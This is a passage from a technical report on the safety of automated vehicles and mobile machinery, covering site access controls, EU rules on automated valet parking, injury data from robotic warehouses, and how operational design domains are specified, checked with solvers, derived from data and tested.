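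Making room for the clearances can also be difficult. DGUV notes that aisles between racks often lack 0.5 metres on both sides of the truck because operators want the space for storage. A truck 1.2 metres wide would need an aisle more than 2.2 metres wide, with almost half of it empty. An operator who cannot spare that space has to look at the standard's stricter combinations or keep people out of the aisle.

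The zones are still changing. The 2023 edition updated the annex that contains them, so a designer should check the 2020 figures before relying on them. DIN published a draft of the next revision, *Flurförderzeuge* (2026), in June 2026.

### A warehouse, a yard, a port and a mine

ISO 3691-4 suits a warehouse better than it suits the other three sites. It describes the floor as a level, smooth, prepared surface, and it has no safety requirements for towed trailers, which are what a truck yard mainly handles. DGUV therefore recommends the standard's person-detection rules only as a minimum for other vehicles. It also lists depots, harbour loading areas, quarries and gravel pits among the places where an operator can limit access.

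The four sites use similar controls but have different weak points. The table shows typical arrangements.

| Site | Limiting entry | Ordering traffic | Hardest to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Staff badges, and fences around robot areas | Marked aisles and reserved crossings | Pickers who step out from between racks |
| Truck yard | A gatehouse and rules for visiting drivers | A one-way loop and painted walkways | Drivers new to the site, snow and ice |
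| Port terminal | A fenced stacking area with handover points at its edge | Routes assigned by a central computer | Repair crews and outside hauliers |
| Mine with autonomous haulage | Closed haul roads, and transponders on other vehicles | Central dispatch | Roads that move as digging advances, rain and dust |

A warehouse is sheltered from the weather, and its racks stay in place for months. In a yard, the operator can set fixed routes but can't control the surface, which may be dry at noon and icy by six. The yard also depends on outside drivers, because other companies' trucks bring in the trailers. A port depends on outside drivers too, but it has more room to keep them apart from the driverless vehicles, for example by having them hand over containers at the edge of the automated area.

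A mine has almost no passers-by, but it has many working vehicles besides the haul trucks, such as graders, water trucks and pickups. If each carries a transponder, the central system can keep the haul trucks away from them, but not from a vehicle whose transponder has failed or a surveyor who has left their vehicle. These gaps are more serious because haul trucks are so heavy. A 400-tonne haul truck at 40 km/h carries about 12,000 times the energy of a 1-tonne warehouse vehicle at 2 metres per second. A bumper that stops the vehicle on contact is a reasonable last defence in a warehouse but would be useless on a haul road.

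### Automated valet parking

The clearest example of site control in law is automated valet parking, in which a driver leaves the car at a car park's drop-off point and the car finds a space by itself. Since 2022, EU law had allowed makers to sell fully automated vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift this limit, starting with valet parking.

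The Commission acted partly because makers already had systems ready for large-scale production and international rules on steering and braking now covered them. Its technical conditions depend heavily on the place. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and the maker must set the actual limit to suit the car park, including how narrow it is. In normal operation, a driver can hand the car over or take it back only in a parking space or at a designated transition location. A system that depends on sensors or markers in the building must not start if they fail to supply adequate information.

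The Commission's rule on collisions is stricter than that of ISO 3691-4. A car in valet mode must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross its path or stand in it. The tests include an object that crosses in front of the car, with and without something hiding it. Testers also take the smallest object that the car must detect and place it behind a bend and within a metre of the top and bottom of ramps, where sensors can easily miss it. They then cut the wireless link, disconnect a sensor and cause a critical fault in the building's equipment.

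One weak point is that the maker specifies this "smallest relevant object", which the Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a system can't detect a crawling toddler, the maker could choose an older child as the test object and still meet that definition. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can require more test scenarios within the ODD, so the rigour of the test depends largely on whether the authority challenges the maker's choice.

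The Commission also expects the car park to change. The operating manual must name the people responsible for each task and include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. If the owner wanted to close a ramp for repairs and run two-way traffic on the other, someone would have to assess that change before the work began. The maker remains solely responsible for compliance even if another company runs the system, so it has good reason to set out the car park owner's duties in a contract.

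A car does not have to stop for an apparent ODD exit if a brief positioning error made it seem to be outside the permitted area and the system then confirms that it is inside. But a car that recognises misuse or damage to itself must go straight to a minimal risk condition.

### Where site controls fail

A gate that lets vehicles through can let people through as well. AUVA describes automatic doors that normally stay closed. A vehicle requests an opening and waits for clearance, and the door must then stay open until the vehicle has passed. A worker in a hurry can follow it through. In areas closed to people, DGUV requires that opening an access door affect the vehicles' controls so that anyone who enters is safe. But a door that opens for a vehicle fifty times an hour cannot stop the whole fleet each time, so it needs a sensor that can distinguish a person from a truck.

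Fire doors raise the opposite problem. They normally stay open and typically begin to close about 20 seconds after an alarm, even if something is in the way. AUVA therefore warns that the control system must not stop a vehicle in the doorway. Programming every vehicle to halt as soon as the alarm sounds might leave one holding a fire door open.

Maintenance brings people into an area that is normally kept safe by keeping them out. DGUV requires a maintenance mode in which staff move vehicles one at a time, under manual control and at reduced speed. Automatic operation may resume only after everyone has left, the doors are closed and somebody has authorised the restart from outside. This procedure can still fail if one of two technicians comes out, wrongly assumes that the other has already left, and authorises the restart. To prevent this, technicians in many industries each put a personal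 padlock on the machine's switch, and the machine cannot restart until every padlock has been removed.

Visitors and contractors are harder to instruct than staff. Yearly instruction works for employees, but a haulier's driver may come only once, at night, and speak none of the languages on the leaflet. DGUV requires rules in every necessary form, such as signs for people and electronic signals for vehicles. Each rule then has two versions, and a contractor who moves a sign during roadworks may not know that someone must also update the vehicles' map.

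Production pressure encourages staff to bypass the controls. If a truck stops whenever anyone comes near and forty orders are waiting, a supervisor may wedge a door open, send forklifts across the robots' lane or ask a technician to shrink the detection field. Each shortcut saves a few minutes and usually hurts nobody, so it tends to become routine. Repeated stops at the same crossing in the vehicles' logs can be a sign of the habit. AUVA recommends storing detailed data for at least seven days, which is long enough to investigate an accident but too short to spot a shortcut that has spread over months.

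People can also be hurt when detection works. Blaise (2026), an engineer at the French occupational safety institute INRS, points out that a machine, its load or an obstacle it has struck can fall on a person. DGUV gives the example of a vehicle that knocks over scaffolding. A truck's sensors may correctly show an empty path while a stack of crates beside it is about to fall on someone in the next aisle, so the operator also has to control how staff stack goods near the route.

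### Injuries in robotic warehouses

The best figures on injuries come from Amazon's warehouses. *Lucy and the chocolate factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2024) uses yearly injury records to compare sites with and without robots. An earlier version covered 141 warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones and traumatic falls, and 77% more non-severe ones.

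Suppose a warehouse without robots has 10 severe injuries and 40 non-severe injuries a year. Applying those percentages gives 6 severe and about 71 non-severe injuries, so the total rises from 50 to 77. Whether a manager considers this an improvement depends on how much more weight they give to severe injuries. A severe injury would have to count nearly eight times as much as a non-severe one for the change to break even.

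Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries to the faster pace of work at robotic sites. *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), a George Mason University article on the study, mentions productivity gains of up to two- to four-fold from automation. In one common arrangement, small vehicles carry shelves to pickers standing at fixed stations, who no longer walk the aisles but may reach and lift more often in an hour. A fence protects them from the vehicles but does not limit the faster work rate that the vehicles make possible.

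Amazon did not choose at random which warehouses got robots, so newer buildings, a different mix of products or less experienced staff could account for some of the difference. The results also come from one company and include injuries from all causes, so they cannot show how many collisions the fences prevented.

OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*, a blog post that draws on three reports, gives a bleaker account of the same company. It describes a warehouse where the serious injury rate nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. The reports attribute this to repetitive work and close timing, with a countdown for each item. This seems to contradict the 40% fall in severe injuries, but "serious" and "severe" may not cover the same injuries, and injuries can rise at one warehouse while the average falls. Both accounts treat pace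 as important, so an operator who installs robots should limit the picking rate as well as vehicle speed.

These percentages don't apply to yards, ports or mines, where the machines are much heavier and fewer people work beside them. An operator there needs the number of incidents per hour of operation and an estimate of how many people were exposed. Even then, a record without injuries, like an event log without accidents, is weak evidence of safety. A fleet of ten yard trucks that runs for a year without injuring anyone could still have a true rate of three injuries a year. Records of near misses build up faster and can show which gate or corner needs attention before anyone is hurt.

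### Separation or a more capable machine

Fences and wide aisles take up space permanently. Widening ten aisles by a metre each uses 10 metres of a building's width. Separation also sacrifices some of the advantages of mobile vehicles over conveyor belts, which AUVA says include open floors and easy access to machines. According to Control Engineering's *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance*, an area without people still needs some protective measures, because collisions can destroy expensive equipment.

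Letting people and vehicles share the space also has drawbacks, mostly lost time. Suppose a truck makes 300 trips a day along a 200-metre route, and the operator reduces its speed from 2 metres per second to 1 because people sometimes cross. Each trip takes 100 seconds longer, adding more than eight hours of truck time a day. If people are near the route only 5% of the time, most of that delay protects nobody. A truck that could reliably detect people and slow down only when they were near would lose about 25 minutes a day.

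A more capable machine is therefore worth most where people are often allowed in but seldom present. It must also be reliable. For sites with limited access, DGUV calls for at least two reliable pieces of information behind each decision, prefers conventional methods to machine learning where they exist, and requires a plausibility check on a learned system's decisions. These requirements raise the price of each vehicle, whereas one fence serves the whole fleet. Extra computing power cannot shorten a truck's braking distance or show it what is behind a rack. A fixed camera at a blind junction can show the hidden area, and the valet-parking rules explicitly allow a car to use sensors in the building.

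Separating people from machines is usually the better choice where the machines are heavy or fast and people have little reason to be there, such as on a haul road or in a container stack. In a packing hall where staff cross the floor all day, they would soon bypass a fence, so slow vehicles with good detection make more sense. Many sites need both, with fences along the long runs and shared space at the ends. Someone also has to be able to stop the vehicles from a central point, which DGUV requires for all but the simplest fixed lane. The EU Machinery Regulation sets its own supervision requirement for autonomous mobile machinery.

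DGUV allows automated operation beyond the restricted area only for vehicles that meet the requirements for public roads. A truck that carries freight between two depots must therefore be able to handle bad weather, unfamiliar road users and their mistakes, however well the operator controls the yards at either end.

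## Writing the domain down

Suppose a haulier plans to run a driverless truck between two depots 18 kilometres apart. The route is mostly dual carriageway, with a short stretch of ordinary road and a yard at each end. Nobody rides in the cab, so the truck needs a Level 4 system. Its maker has to describe the truck's ODD in terms that the haulier, the highway authority and the regulator will all interpret the same way, and that the truck's software can compare with its sensor readings.

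### Scenery, environment and moving elements

ISO 34503 divides conditions into scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is anything with a fixed position, even if its state changes, so ISO counts a lifting bridge as scenery. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), the original text of PAS 1883, classes parked vehicles as traffic, so a van parked outside a depot gate is a dynamic element.

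Scenery has six subgroups: zones, drivable areas, junctions, special structures, basic road structures and temporary structures. The zones include ports, freight distribution centres and "interference zones", where tall buildings, overhead wires or dense foliage can disturb signals. The drivable area needs the most detail, and ISO asks for its type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. An edge may be a painted line, a gravel shoulder or a snowbank, and the difference matters for a truck that finds its lane by detecting painted lines. Khastgir lists tunnels and rail crossings among the special structures, and road works and refuse collection among the temporary ones.

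Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Khastgir specifies how to measure most of them:

- Rain is in millimetres an hour.
- Wind is in metres per second, as an average over several minutes plus a gust value, which is the highest three-second average.
- Snowfall depends on how far a person can see through it, so "light" snow leaves more than a kilometre of visibility.
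- Daytime means more than 2,000 lux and night means less than 1 lux.

Connectivity includes satellite positioning and the vehicle's links to other vehicles and roadside equipment. The dynamic elements are the vehicle itself, including its speed, and the traffic, including its density and the kinds of road user in it.

The writer may choose how much detail to give, but a broad term covers everything beneath it in the taxonomy. A specification that allows "rainfall" without further detail therefore includes a cloudburst, which Khastgir puts at more than 100 millimetres an hour. ISO also requires an objective measurement for every attribute. If the taxonomy lacks an attribute that matters at a site, the writer can add it, but must put it in the right group, justify it and avoid contradicting the existing attributes.

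### Allowed, excluded and conditional

Each statement in ISO's format includes a condition, excludes it, or makes it depend on another. Khastgir's examples are in plain English. One allows motorways, A-roads and B-roads, does not allow minor roads, and adds an exception: "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]." The same domain also appears as a checklist with a yes or no beside each road type. A checklist is quicker to complete, but this one omits the exception because its line for motorways has no place for a condition about rain.

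Software needs a stricter format than English sentences. ASAM (2025), an association of carmakers, suppliers and tool vendors, released version 1.0.0 of its OpenODD format in April 2025. Engineers can use it to store a domain as a spreadsheet or in YAML, a text format that people and programs can read, and to convert between the two.

Any format also needs a rule for conditions the writer leaves out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenODD's two modes. Restrictive mode excludes everything the writer does not list, while permissive mode includes it. The writer can set the mode for the whole domain or for a single attribute.

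Suppose the truck's specification does not mention hail. In permissive mode, the truck may drive through a hailstorm that nobody considered. In restrictive mode, hail is outside the ODD and the truck should not set out. Restrictive mode is usually the safer default, because after an oversight the haulier loses a trip instead of exposing other road users to an untested condition.

Restrictive mode protects less than it seems to. The word "rainfall" still includes every intensity of rain, and excluding hail on paper doesn't give the truck a way to detect it. If the writer applied the mode to everything, a hot-air balloon over the road would count as an ODD exit. An earlier ASAM concept paper on OpenODD gives a more workable rule. The list of attributes can never be exhaustive, but the description must place every attribute on the list either inside or outside the domain. A domain can therefore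 be complete only in relation to an agreed list, and the truck still needs a general response, such as slowing down, to things not on it.

### A specification for the truck

The limits in this table are invented, but they show what a specification could look like. A manufacturer would get the real numbers from tests and calculations.

| Attribute | Group | Limit | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Scenery | The mapped route and both yards | Satellite positioning, matched to the map |
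| Lane width | Scenery | At least 3.5 m | Map and cameras |
| Road works | Scenery | None, except those surveyed that day | Highway authority's data feed and cameras |
| Rain | Environment | Up to 7.5 mm an hour, averaged over one minute at the truck | Rain sensor on the cab |
| Visibility | Environment | At least 200 m | Optical visibility sensor on the cab |
| Wind gusts | Environment | Up to 15 m/s, as a three-second average | Weather station on the route's most exposed bridge |
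| Road temperature | Environment | At least 3 °C | Infrared sensor under the truck |
| Light | Environment | At least 2,000 lux, averaged over one minute | Light sensor on the roof |
| Data connection | Environment | No gap longer than 10 seconds | The truck's modem |
| Truck's speed | Dynamic | Up to 80 km/h, 60 km/h on a wet road and 10 km/h in the yards | Wheel-speed sensors and a road-wetness sensor |

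The light limit uses a one-minute average because the truck would otherwise leave its ODD whenever it passed under a bridge. Besides position and lane width, digital maps can supply permissions for automated driving. NDS.Live, a map format from the NDS Association, attaches these permissions to individual map features and can make them depend on the time of day or the day of the week.

The speed limit is lower on a wet road because the truck needs more distance to stop. Suppose it takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a dry road but 2.5 on a wet one. From 80 km/h it stops in about 73 metres on the dry road and 110 on the wet one. From 60 km/h on the wet road it stops in about 64 metres, so the lower limit keeps its stopping distance under the 73 metres it needs on a dry road at 80 km/h.

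ISO's example of a conditional rule lowers the maximum speed from 70 to 40 km/h in rain. The depot truck's rule has to depend on whether the road surface is wet, which is why the truck needs another sensor. If the rule depended only on falling rain, the truck would speed up to 80 km/h when a shower ended, even though the road was still soaked.

The table doesn't exclude people on foot, even from the dual carriageway. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from a British innovation centre for transport, argues that a Level 4 vehicle's ODD should contain only conditions that people can predict before the vehicle commits to entering them. A maker could not reasonably include multi-lane highways but exclude being overtaken, because another driver might overtake at any moment. Similarly, someone may climb out of a broken-down car on the dual carriageway, so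 the truck must be able to handle that. The rain limit meets the same requirement because the trip takes less than half an hour, and a dispatcher can usually see heavy rain on the radar before the truck leaves.

### Faults to look for

A common fault is a limit that nobody can measure, such as "light rain". ISO's figure of less than 2.5 millimetres an hour only partly solves the problem. Khastgir also requires the writer to state the period and area over which the rain is measured. If 2 millimetres fall in ten minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, a gauge at the depot that reports hourly totals will show light rain. But during those ten minutes the truck was driving through rain falling at 12 millimetres an hour, which Khastgir classes as heavy.

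The examples in PAS 1883 show how easily such faults get into a text. Khastgir describes a trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London twice, once as a checklist and once in sentences. The checklist allows snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", without giving a depth. The sentences allow both without this restriction, so a vehicle that followed them could enter water that the checklist was meant to rule out.

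Another example in PAS 1883 allows bends with a radius of curvature of less than "1/500 m". The figure makes sense as a curvature, which would permit bends with a radius of more than 500 metres, but read literally it permits only those with a radius of less than 2 millimetres. Units can also change between documents. The speed limit that drops from 70 to 40 in rain is in miles per hour in PAS 1883 and in kilometres per hour in ISO's version. Both limits are only illustrations, but an engineer who copied the number from one and the unit from the other would get the speed wrong by about 60%.

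Some attributes matter only in combination. An empty trailer catches as much wind as a full one but weighs far less, so the table's gust limit could be right for a full trailer and dangerous for an empty one. Adding a row for weight would not fix this, because every weight is acceptable on its own. The specification needs a rule about the pair, such as excluding gusts above 10 metres per second when the trailer and its load weigh less than 10 tonnes. Connected Places Catapult gives the example of a priority junction on a road with a speed limit above 40 mph. It also points out that a geofence is a clumsy way to ban rural roads at night, since it needs separate maps for day and night. Ten attributes make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so a team can discuss every pair but will probably have to choose which larger combinations to discuss.

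An attribute can also be missing, as temporary road works often are. If the maker approves the route in March and a crew closes one lane in May, the route is still inside the geofence, but it now has cones, narrow lanes and two sets of painted lines. Connected Places Catapult recommends stating which changes to the road network the domain allows and treating any other change as an ODD exit. The truck's specification does this by allowing only road works that someone has surveyed that day.

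Writers also tend to record road rules as if they described how people behave. A sign that bans cycling makes cyclists less likely but does not keep them out. Connected Places Catapult suggests that a specification may have to state both the rules on a road and the behaviour the vehicle can handle, because neither is a reliable guide to the other.

A correct specification can change meaning without anyone editing it. If a new edition of the taxonomy raised the lower limit of "heavy rain" from 7.6 to 10 millimetres an hour, every domain that excluded heavy rain would widen. Connected Places Catapult therefore recommends tying each specification to one version of the language, and showing the user any changes in meaning when someone converts it to another version. Writing the number as well as the word also avoids the problem.

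### Checking the text with a solver

A program can find some of these faults. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates a domain from YAML into logical formulas and passes them to the solver Z3, which searches for values that make all the formulas true together. If such values exist, the formulas are "satisfiable".

The tool runs two kinds of check. In the consistency check, the solver looks for any situation that satisfies the domain. If none exists, the text contradicts itself. In the situation check, the engineer adds the current conditions, and the solver tests whether they are compatible with the domain.

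The worked example is a parking assistant. Its domain requires a parking space longer than 12 metres on a curve. It excludes spaces that have a puddle or snow on the surface and also lie on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The test space is 13 metres long, on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder. It meets the requirements but matches the exclusion, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the assistant is outside its ODD. Snow would have been acceptable if the space were not on the shoulder or partly in the lane, a dependency that a checklist cannot record.

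An engineer could write the truck's wet-road rule in the same way, by excluding every situation in which:

road = wet and speed > 60 km/h

Suppose a colleague, worried about slow trucks on the dual carriageway, then excludes speeds below 65 km/h there. The truck now has no permitted speed on the dual carriageway when it is wet. The consistency check will not find this conflict, because the domain is still satisfiable on a dry day. To find it, the engineer has to enter "wet" and "dual carriageway" as the current conditions, leave the speed open, and let the solver search for an allowed speed. A team should run this check for each situation it expects the truck to handle.

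Leaving a value open is useful during design but dangerous while the vehicle is driving. If the wetness sensor fails and the truck reports only that it is travelling at 75 km/h, the solver can assume a dry road and return "satisfiable". Engineers can guard against this by also checking whether the same readings are compatible with a breach of the domain. If both checks return "satisfiable", the readings do not show whether the truck is inside the domain, and it should act as if it were outside.

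The parking example also has a permissive gap. Its surface attribute accepts any text, and the domain excludes only "puddle" and "snow_covered", so it would still allow a surface that a sensor reported as "ice", or as "snow-covered" with a hyphen. The writer can close the gap by listing the permitted surfaces instead.

Rafie and colleagues checked their translations against expected results in 145 unit tests. They also tried the tool on confidential material from vehicle makers and timed it on up to 5,000 situations, using one small domain and another with 1,000 variables. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. These results are good evidence that the translation works, but a solver applies whatever limit the maker chose, even a wrong one, and cannot determine whether 60 km/h is slow enough on a wet road.

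### Conditions that nobody can fully specify

Writing the domain down faces an objection from within machine learning. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers mostly use learned models because they can't fully specify the domain. Nobody can write down every way a person may appear in a camera image, so developers train a model on examples. Asking them to list the conditions in which the model works seems to require the same specification they couldn't write in the first place.

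The objection is right about images but does not apply equally to everything else. Dario and colleagues accept that engineers can specify conditions for the system as a whole, such as position, speed and weather. The limits in the truck's table are of this kind and remain useful even if the truck's perception is entirely learned. But the table cannot guarantee that the perception works everywhere within those limits. A low sun, a wet road and a pale trailer ahead may all be within the ODD, yet in combination still cause the camera-based perception to fail.

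Engineers can narrow the gap by translating conditions in the world into properties of the sensor data. Dario and colleagues describe how engineers did this for landing aircraft by camera, using the geometry of the approach to convert limits on the aircraft's position into limits on how the runway appears in the image. For the truck, engineers could specify how many pixels tall a person must appear at the stopping distance, though this would not account for clothing, posture or glare.

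Another approach is to derive the domain from records of operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each record as a point whose coordinates are measurements. For the truck, these could be speed, rain, gusts and trailer weight during trips with a safety driver. The method then works as follows:

1. Label the records as inside or outside the domain, and set some of the inside records aside for step 5.
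2. Merge inside records that are too close together for the recording equipment to distinguish, so that a thousand identical trips do not count as a thousand different conditions.
3. Centre a bell-shaped function on each remaining inside record. It equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. It is wider where other records are close by and narrower around an isolated one.
4. Combine the functions into one score for any set of conditions, and compute this score at every outside record. Where it is too high, shrink the function that contributes most, and repeat until every outside record is below a chosen limit.
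5. Use the records from step 1 to choose the score at which the domain ends, so that it wrongly excludes no more than an agreed share of similar records in future.

If αᵢ(x) is the value that the function around record *i* takes at conditions *x*, the combined score is:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Two nearby records that each contribute 0.6 give a score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. Conditions therefore score highly when they lie near several recorded ones. The method also captures limits on combinations of conditions without anyone having to write a rule for them. If safety drivers always slowed down in heavy rain, the log would contain no points at 80 km/h in heavy rain, and the derived domain would largely exclude that combination.

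Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial domains with known boundaries and on the parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system for vertical and horizontal manoeuvres. For the aircraft, they built domains from 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states and checked each with a million new points. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the known domain. But with the boundary set to exclude 10% of similar records, it accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the records included no states from large parts of either domain.

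They also removed a region from the vertical domain to see whether the method would exclude it. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the records, wrongly accepted 55% of the test points in the removed region. The new method accepted 4%, and about 0.5% once it had examples from the region marked as outside the domain.

For the depot truck, this caution would mean that the haulier loses some trips, but the truck would seldom enter unfamiliar conditions. The more serious limit is that the method finds where the records are dense, and driving there may not be safe. If safety drivers often drove at 80 km/h in fog and happened to meet nothing, the derived domain would include fast driving in fog. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they have not tested the method with mislabelled records or with conditions that change between development and use.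 The method can also work poorly when data are sparse. In an artificial test with five attributes, the default settings and a fixed boundary gave a domain that overlapped the true one by at most 3%, compared with up to 59% when they changed the functions' width. They recommend calibrating the boundary as in step 5, but the truck has ten attributes, and records become sparser with each one.

The method therefore answers only part of the objection. It can replace a guess about where to set a limit, but people still have to decide what to measure. If a log omits trailer weights, for example, engineers cannot learn from it that empty trailers are unstable in wind. Christensen and colleagues intend the method to support expert judgement. For the truck, engineers could sensibly choose the attributes and write the firm exclusions, then use the records to look for combinations they have missed.

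### When the work changes the place

The road taxonomy has another gap when applied to farm machinery, because a mower, plough or harvester changes the field with every pass, while a truck leaves the road largely unchanged. Felske and colleagues, some of whom work for the electronics arm of the farm-machinery maker CLAAS, reviewed standards for roads, mines and military vehicles and found that none covered everything a farm machine needs. Size is one difficulty, since a towed sprayer can be more than 48 metres wide. Farms are easier in one respect, because the machines typically travel at 20 km/h or less and can stop within a short distance.

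Felske and colleagues' main addition is a category for the work process, alongside scenery. Its variables each have a starting value, a trigger and a final value. For example, the grass in a strip of field might be 60 centimetres tall until the mower passes and 8 centimetres afterwards. Dust that the machine raises goes under environmental conditions, so the domain can allow for the machine reducing its own visibility. They then derive scenarios from the same description of the job, compare them with the domain, and revise the domain whenever a scenario exposes a gap. They demonstrate the framework on constructed examples, so its value on a working farm is still unproven.

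The idea is useful in logistics too, since digging moves a mine's haul roads and every delivery changes a container stack. It also suits the depot truck, whose trailer might weigh 24 tonnes loaded and 7 tonnes empty. Under the rule for light trailers, unloading lowers the gust limit from 15 metres per second to 10. In gusts of 12 metres per second, the truck can make the delivery within its ODD but cannot return empty, even on the same road in the same weather.

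## Showing that the system is safe throughout the domain

The depot truck's specification allows it to drive at 60 km/h on a wet dual carriageway but doesn't list what the truck must be able to do there. It may have to follow a slow tractor, change lanes to get round a broken-down vehicle, or brake for someone who has climbed out of a car. To show that the truck is safe throughout its ODD, testers first need a list of these tasks, a way to choose the conditions for each test, and criteria for passing.

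### From conditions to behaviours

In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) give one such list, of 21 behaviours. All three work for Torc Robotics, which develops driverless trucks, but they call the list illustrative and say it does not describe the company's own procedures. Eight of the behaviours are for highways, such as merging and responding to a vehicle that cuts in, and eight are for cities, such as stopping at signals and turning left across oncoming traffic. The other five are for "hubs", which include the depots where trucks queue and dock.

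The list distinguishes manoeuvres, behaviours and competencies. Braking is a manoeuvre, because it is a physical action with no goal. Changing lanes to avoid an obstacle is a behaviour. Testers can pass or fail a vehicle only on a competency, which adds conditions and a measure of success to a behaviour. An example is changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap.

An engineer creates a test by taking a behaviour and choosing a value for each part of the ODD. In the worked example, a vehicle has to change lanes around an obstacle on a three-lane highway, at night, in rain, on a slippery surface. Another vehicle is cutting into the target lane, and the two would collide in 1.5 seconds if neither changed course or speed. To pass, the automated vehicle must keep its time to collision above a minimum, which the engineers raise by an illustrative 20% for rain and darkness. It must also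 stay within a limit on sideways acceleration and settle near the centre of the new lane within 3 seconds.

These criteria describe a completed lane change. When another vehicle is 1.5 seconds away, the safest choice may be to stay in the lane and brake, so the tester also needs criteria for that response. Otherwise the test could fail a truck for staying in its lane and pass one that moves into a tight gap.

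The list is also based on the assumption that highway traffic consists only of vehicles, and it includes avoiding pedestrians only among the urban behaviours, although a breakdown can put a pedestrian on any road. The depot truck's testers should therefore start by pairing every behaviour with every type of road in the ODD, then remove only the pairs that cannot occur.

Shinde and colleagues found depots the least researched of the three settings. A depot has its own rules as well as traffic law, so road tests don't transfer directly. To dock, a truck must detect whether the bay is free, whether ground crew are present and whether they have given a clearance signal. Researchers have large public datasets for highways and cities but nothing on that scale for depots. Shinde and colleagues also know of no public benchmark for the handover at the bay, when the system stops driving normally. The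 maker can therefore reuse fewer existing tests for the depot than for any other part of the truck's trip, even though the depot may be the most predictable part.

### Choosing the combinations

The truck's specification has ten attributes. If testers choose four values for each, such as rain at 0, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 millimetres an hour, the number of combinations is:

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

At one minute per test, a single computer would need about two years to simulate all the combinations, and a thousand computers would need 17 and a half hours. A test track running three tests an hour would need 40 years. Testing each combination with 21 behaviours would take 22 million tests, even without varying the timing or the positions of other vehicles. Shinde and colleagues cite research that found a persistent gap between the number of scenarios needed statistically and the number that computers can run.

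Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values from different attributes occur together in at least one test. Ten attributes with four values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each of these has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 pairs of values in total. One test covers 45 of them, because it gives every attribute a value. A suite therefore needs at least 16 tests, and in practice a few dozen are enough.

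Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests than testing every combination, but it can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Suppose the truck becomes unstable only when gusts are strong, the trailer is empty and the road is wet. A suite could test strong gusts with an empty trailer on a dry road, strong gusts with a full trailer on a wet road, and calm air with an empty trailer on a wet road. These tests would cover every pair of the three conditions, and the truck would pass them all.

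If a domain has ten attributes with four values each, there are 120 × 64 = 7,680 ways to choose three attributes and a value for each. Each test covers 120 of these combinations, so a suite of 30 tests covers at most 3,600, or 47%.

Testers can recover some of this by using their knowledge of physics. Wind, trailer weight, road wetness and speed affect stability together, and four values of each make only 256 combinations, which a computer can simulate in just over four hours. Pairwise coverage would then be enough for attributes that probably do not interact, such as the data connection and lane width.

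Even testing all 1,048,576 combinations would leave gaps. A camera might fail at 6 millimetres of rain an hour, between two tested values. The order of events matters too, since a road is most slippery when rain follows a long dry spell. The tests would also miss any attribute that the specification omits. A coverage figure is therefore meaningful only with the list of attributes, values and behaviours behind it. Shinde and colleagues know of no published measure of how well a set of scenarios covers a set of behaviours. They propose developing one and also applying it to fleet logs, by labelling each stretch of driving with its behaviour and conditions.

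### Simulation, track and road

*Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) addresses the next decision, where to run each test. For the depot truck, simulation suits the crosswind tests, because a failure could overturn a real vehicle. A track suits braking on a wet surface and stopping for a pedestrian dummy. Supervised trips on the real route are slow, but they are the only way to encounter events that nobody anticipated when writing the tests.

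A simulation is useful only if its results match reality, so engineers need to repeat some of the simulated tests with a real vehicle. The wet-road speed limit is based on the truck stopping from 60 km/h in about 64 metres. If the real truck takes 71 metres on the track, it is braking at about 2.2 metres per second squared instead of 2.5. It would still stop within the 73 metres the specification allows, but the margin would shrink from 9 metres to 2, and engineers would have to rerun every wet-road simulation.

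Perception is harder to check in simulation than braking is. A simulator has to reproduce drops on a lens, spray from other vehicles and headlights reflected in puddles. A camera system that detects every simulated pedestrian may still miss a real one, so engineers can replay recordings from real rain or compare the system's detections in matched real and simulated scenes.

### What mileage can establish

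A record without accidents is weak evidence of safety, and a short calculation shows how weak. If a truck has accidents at a constant rate of *λ* per mile, independently of one another, the probability of none in *n* miles is e^(−*λn*). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If the depot truck makes 20 trips a day, it covers about 131,000 kilometres in a year. If it injures nobody in that time, the haulier can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one injury per 44,000 kilometres, or three a year.

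The assurance is even weaker for a rare condition. If heavy rain fills 1% of the distance, the truck has driven only about 1,300 kilometres in it, and the upper limit on the injury rate is one per 440 kilometres. To get the same assurance for rain as for all driving, the truck would have to cover 100 times the total distance, unless the haulier deliberately sends it out in the rain.

The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. Distance driven before a software update counts only if engineers can show that the update didn't make the truck perform worse in those conditions.

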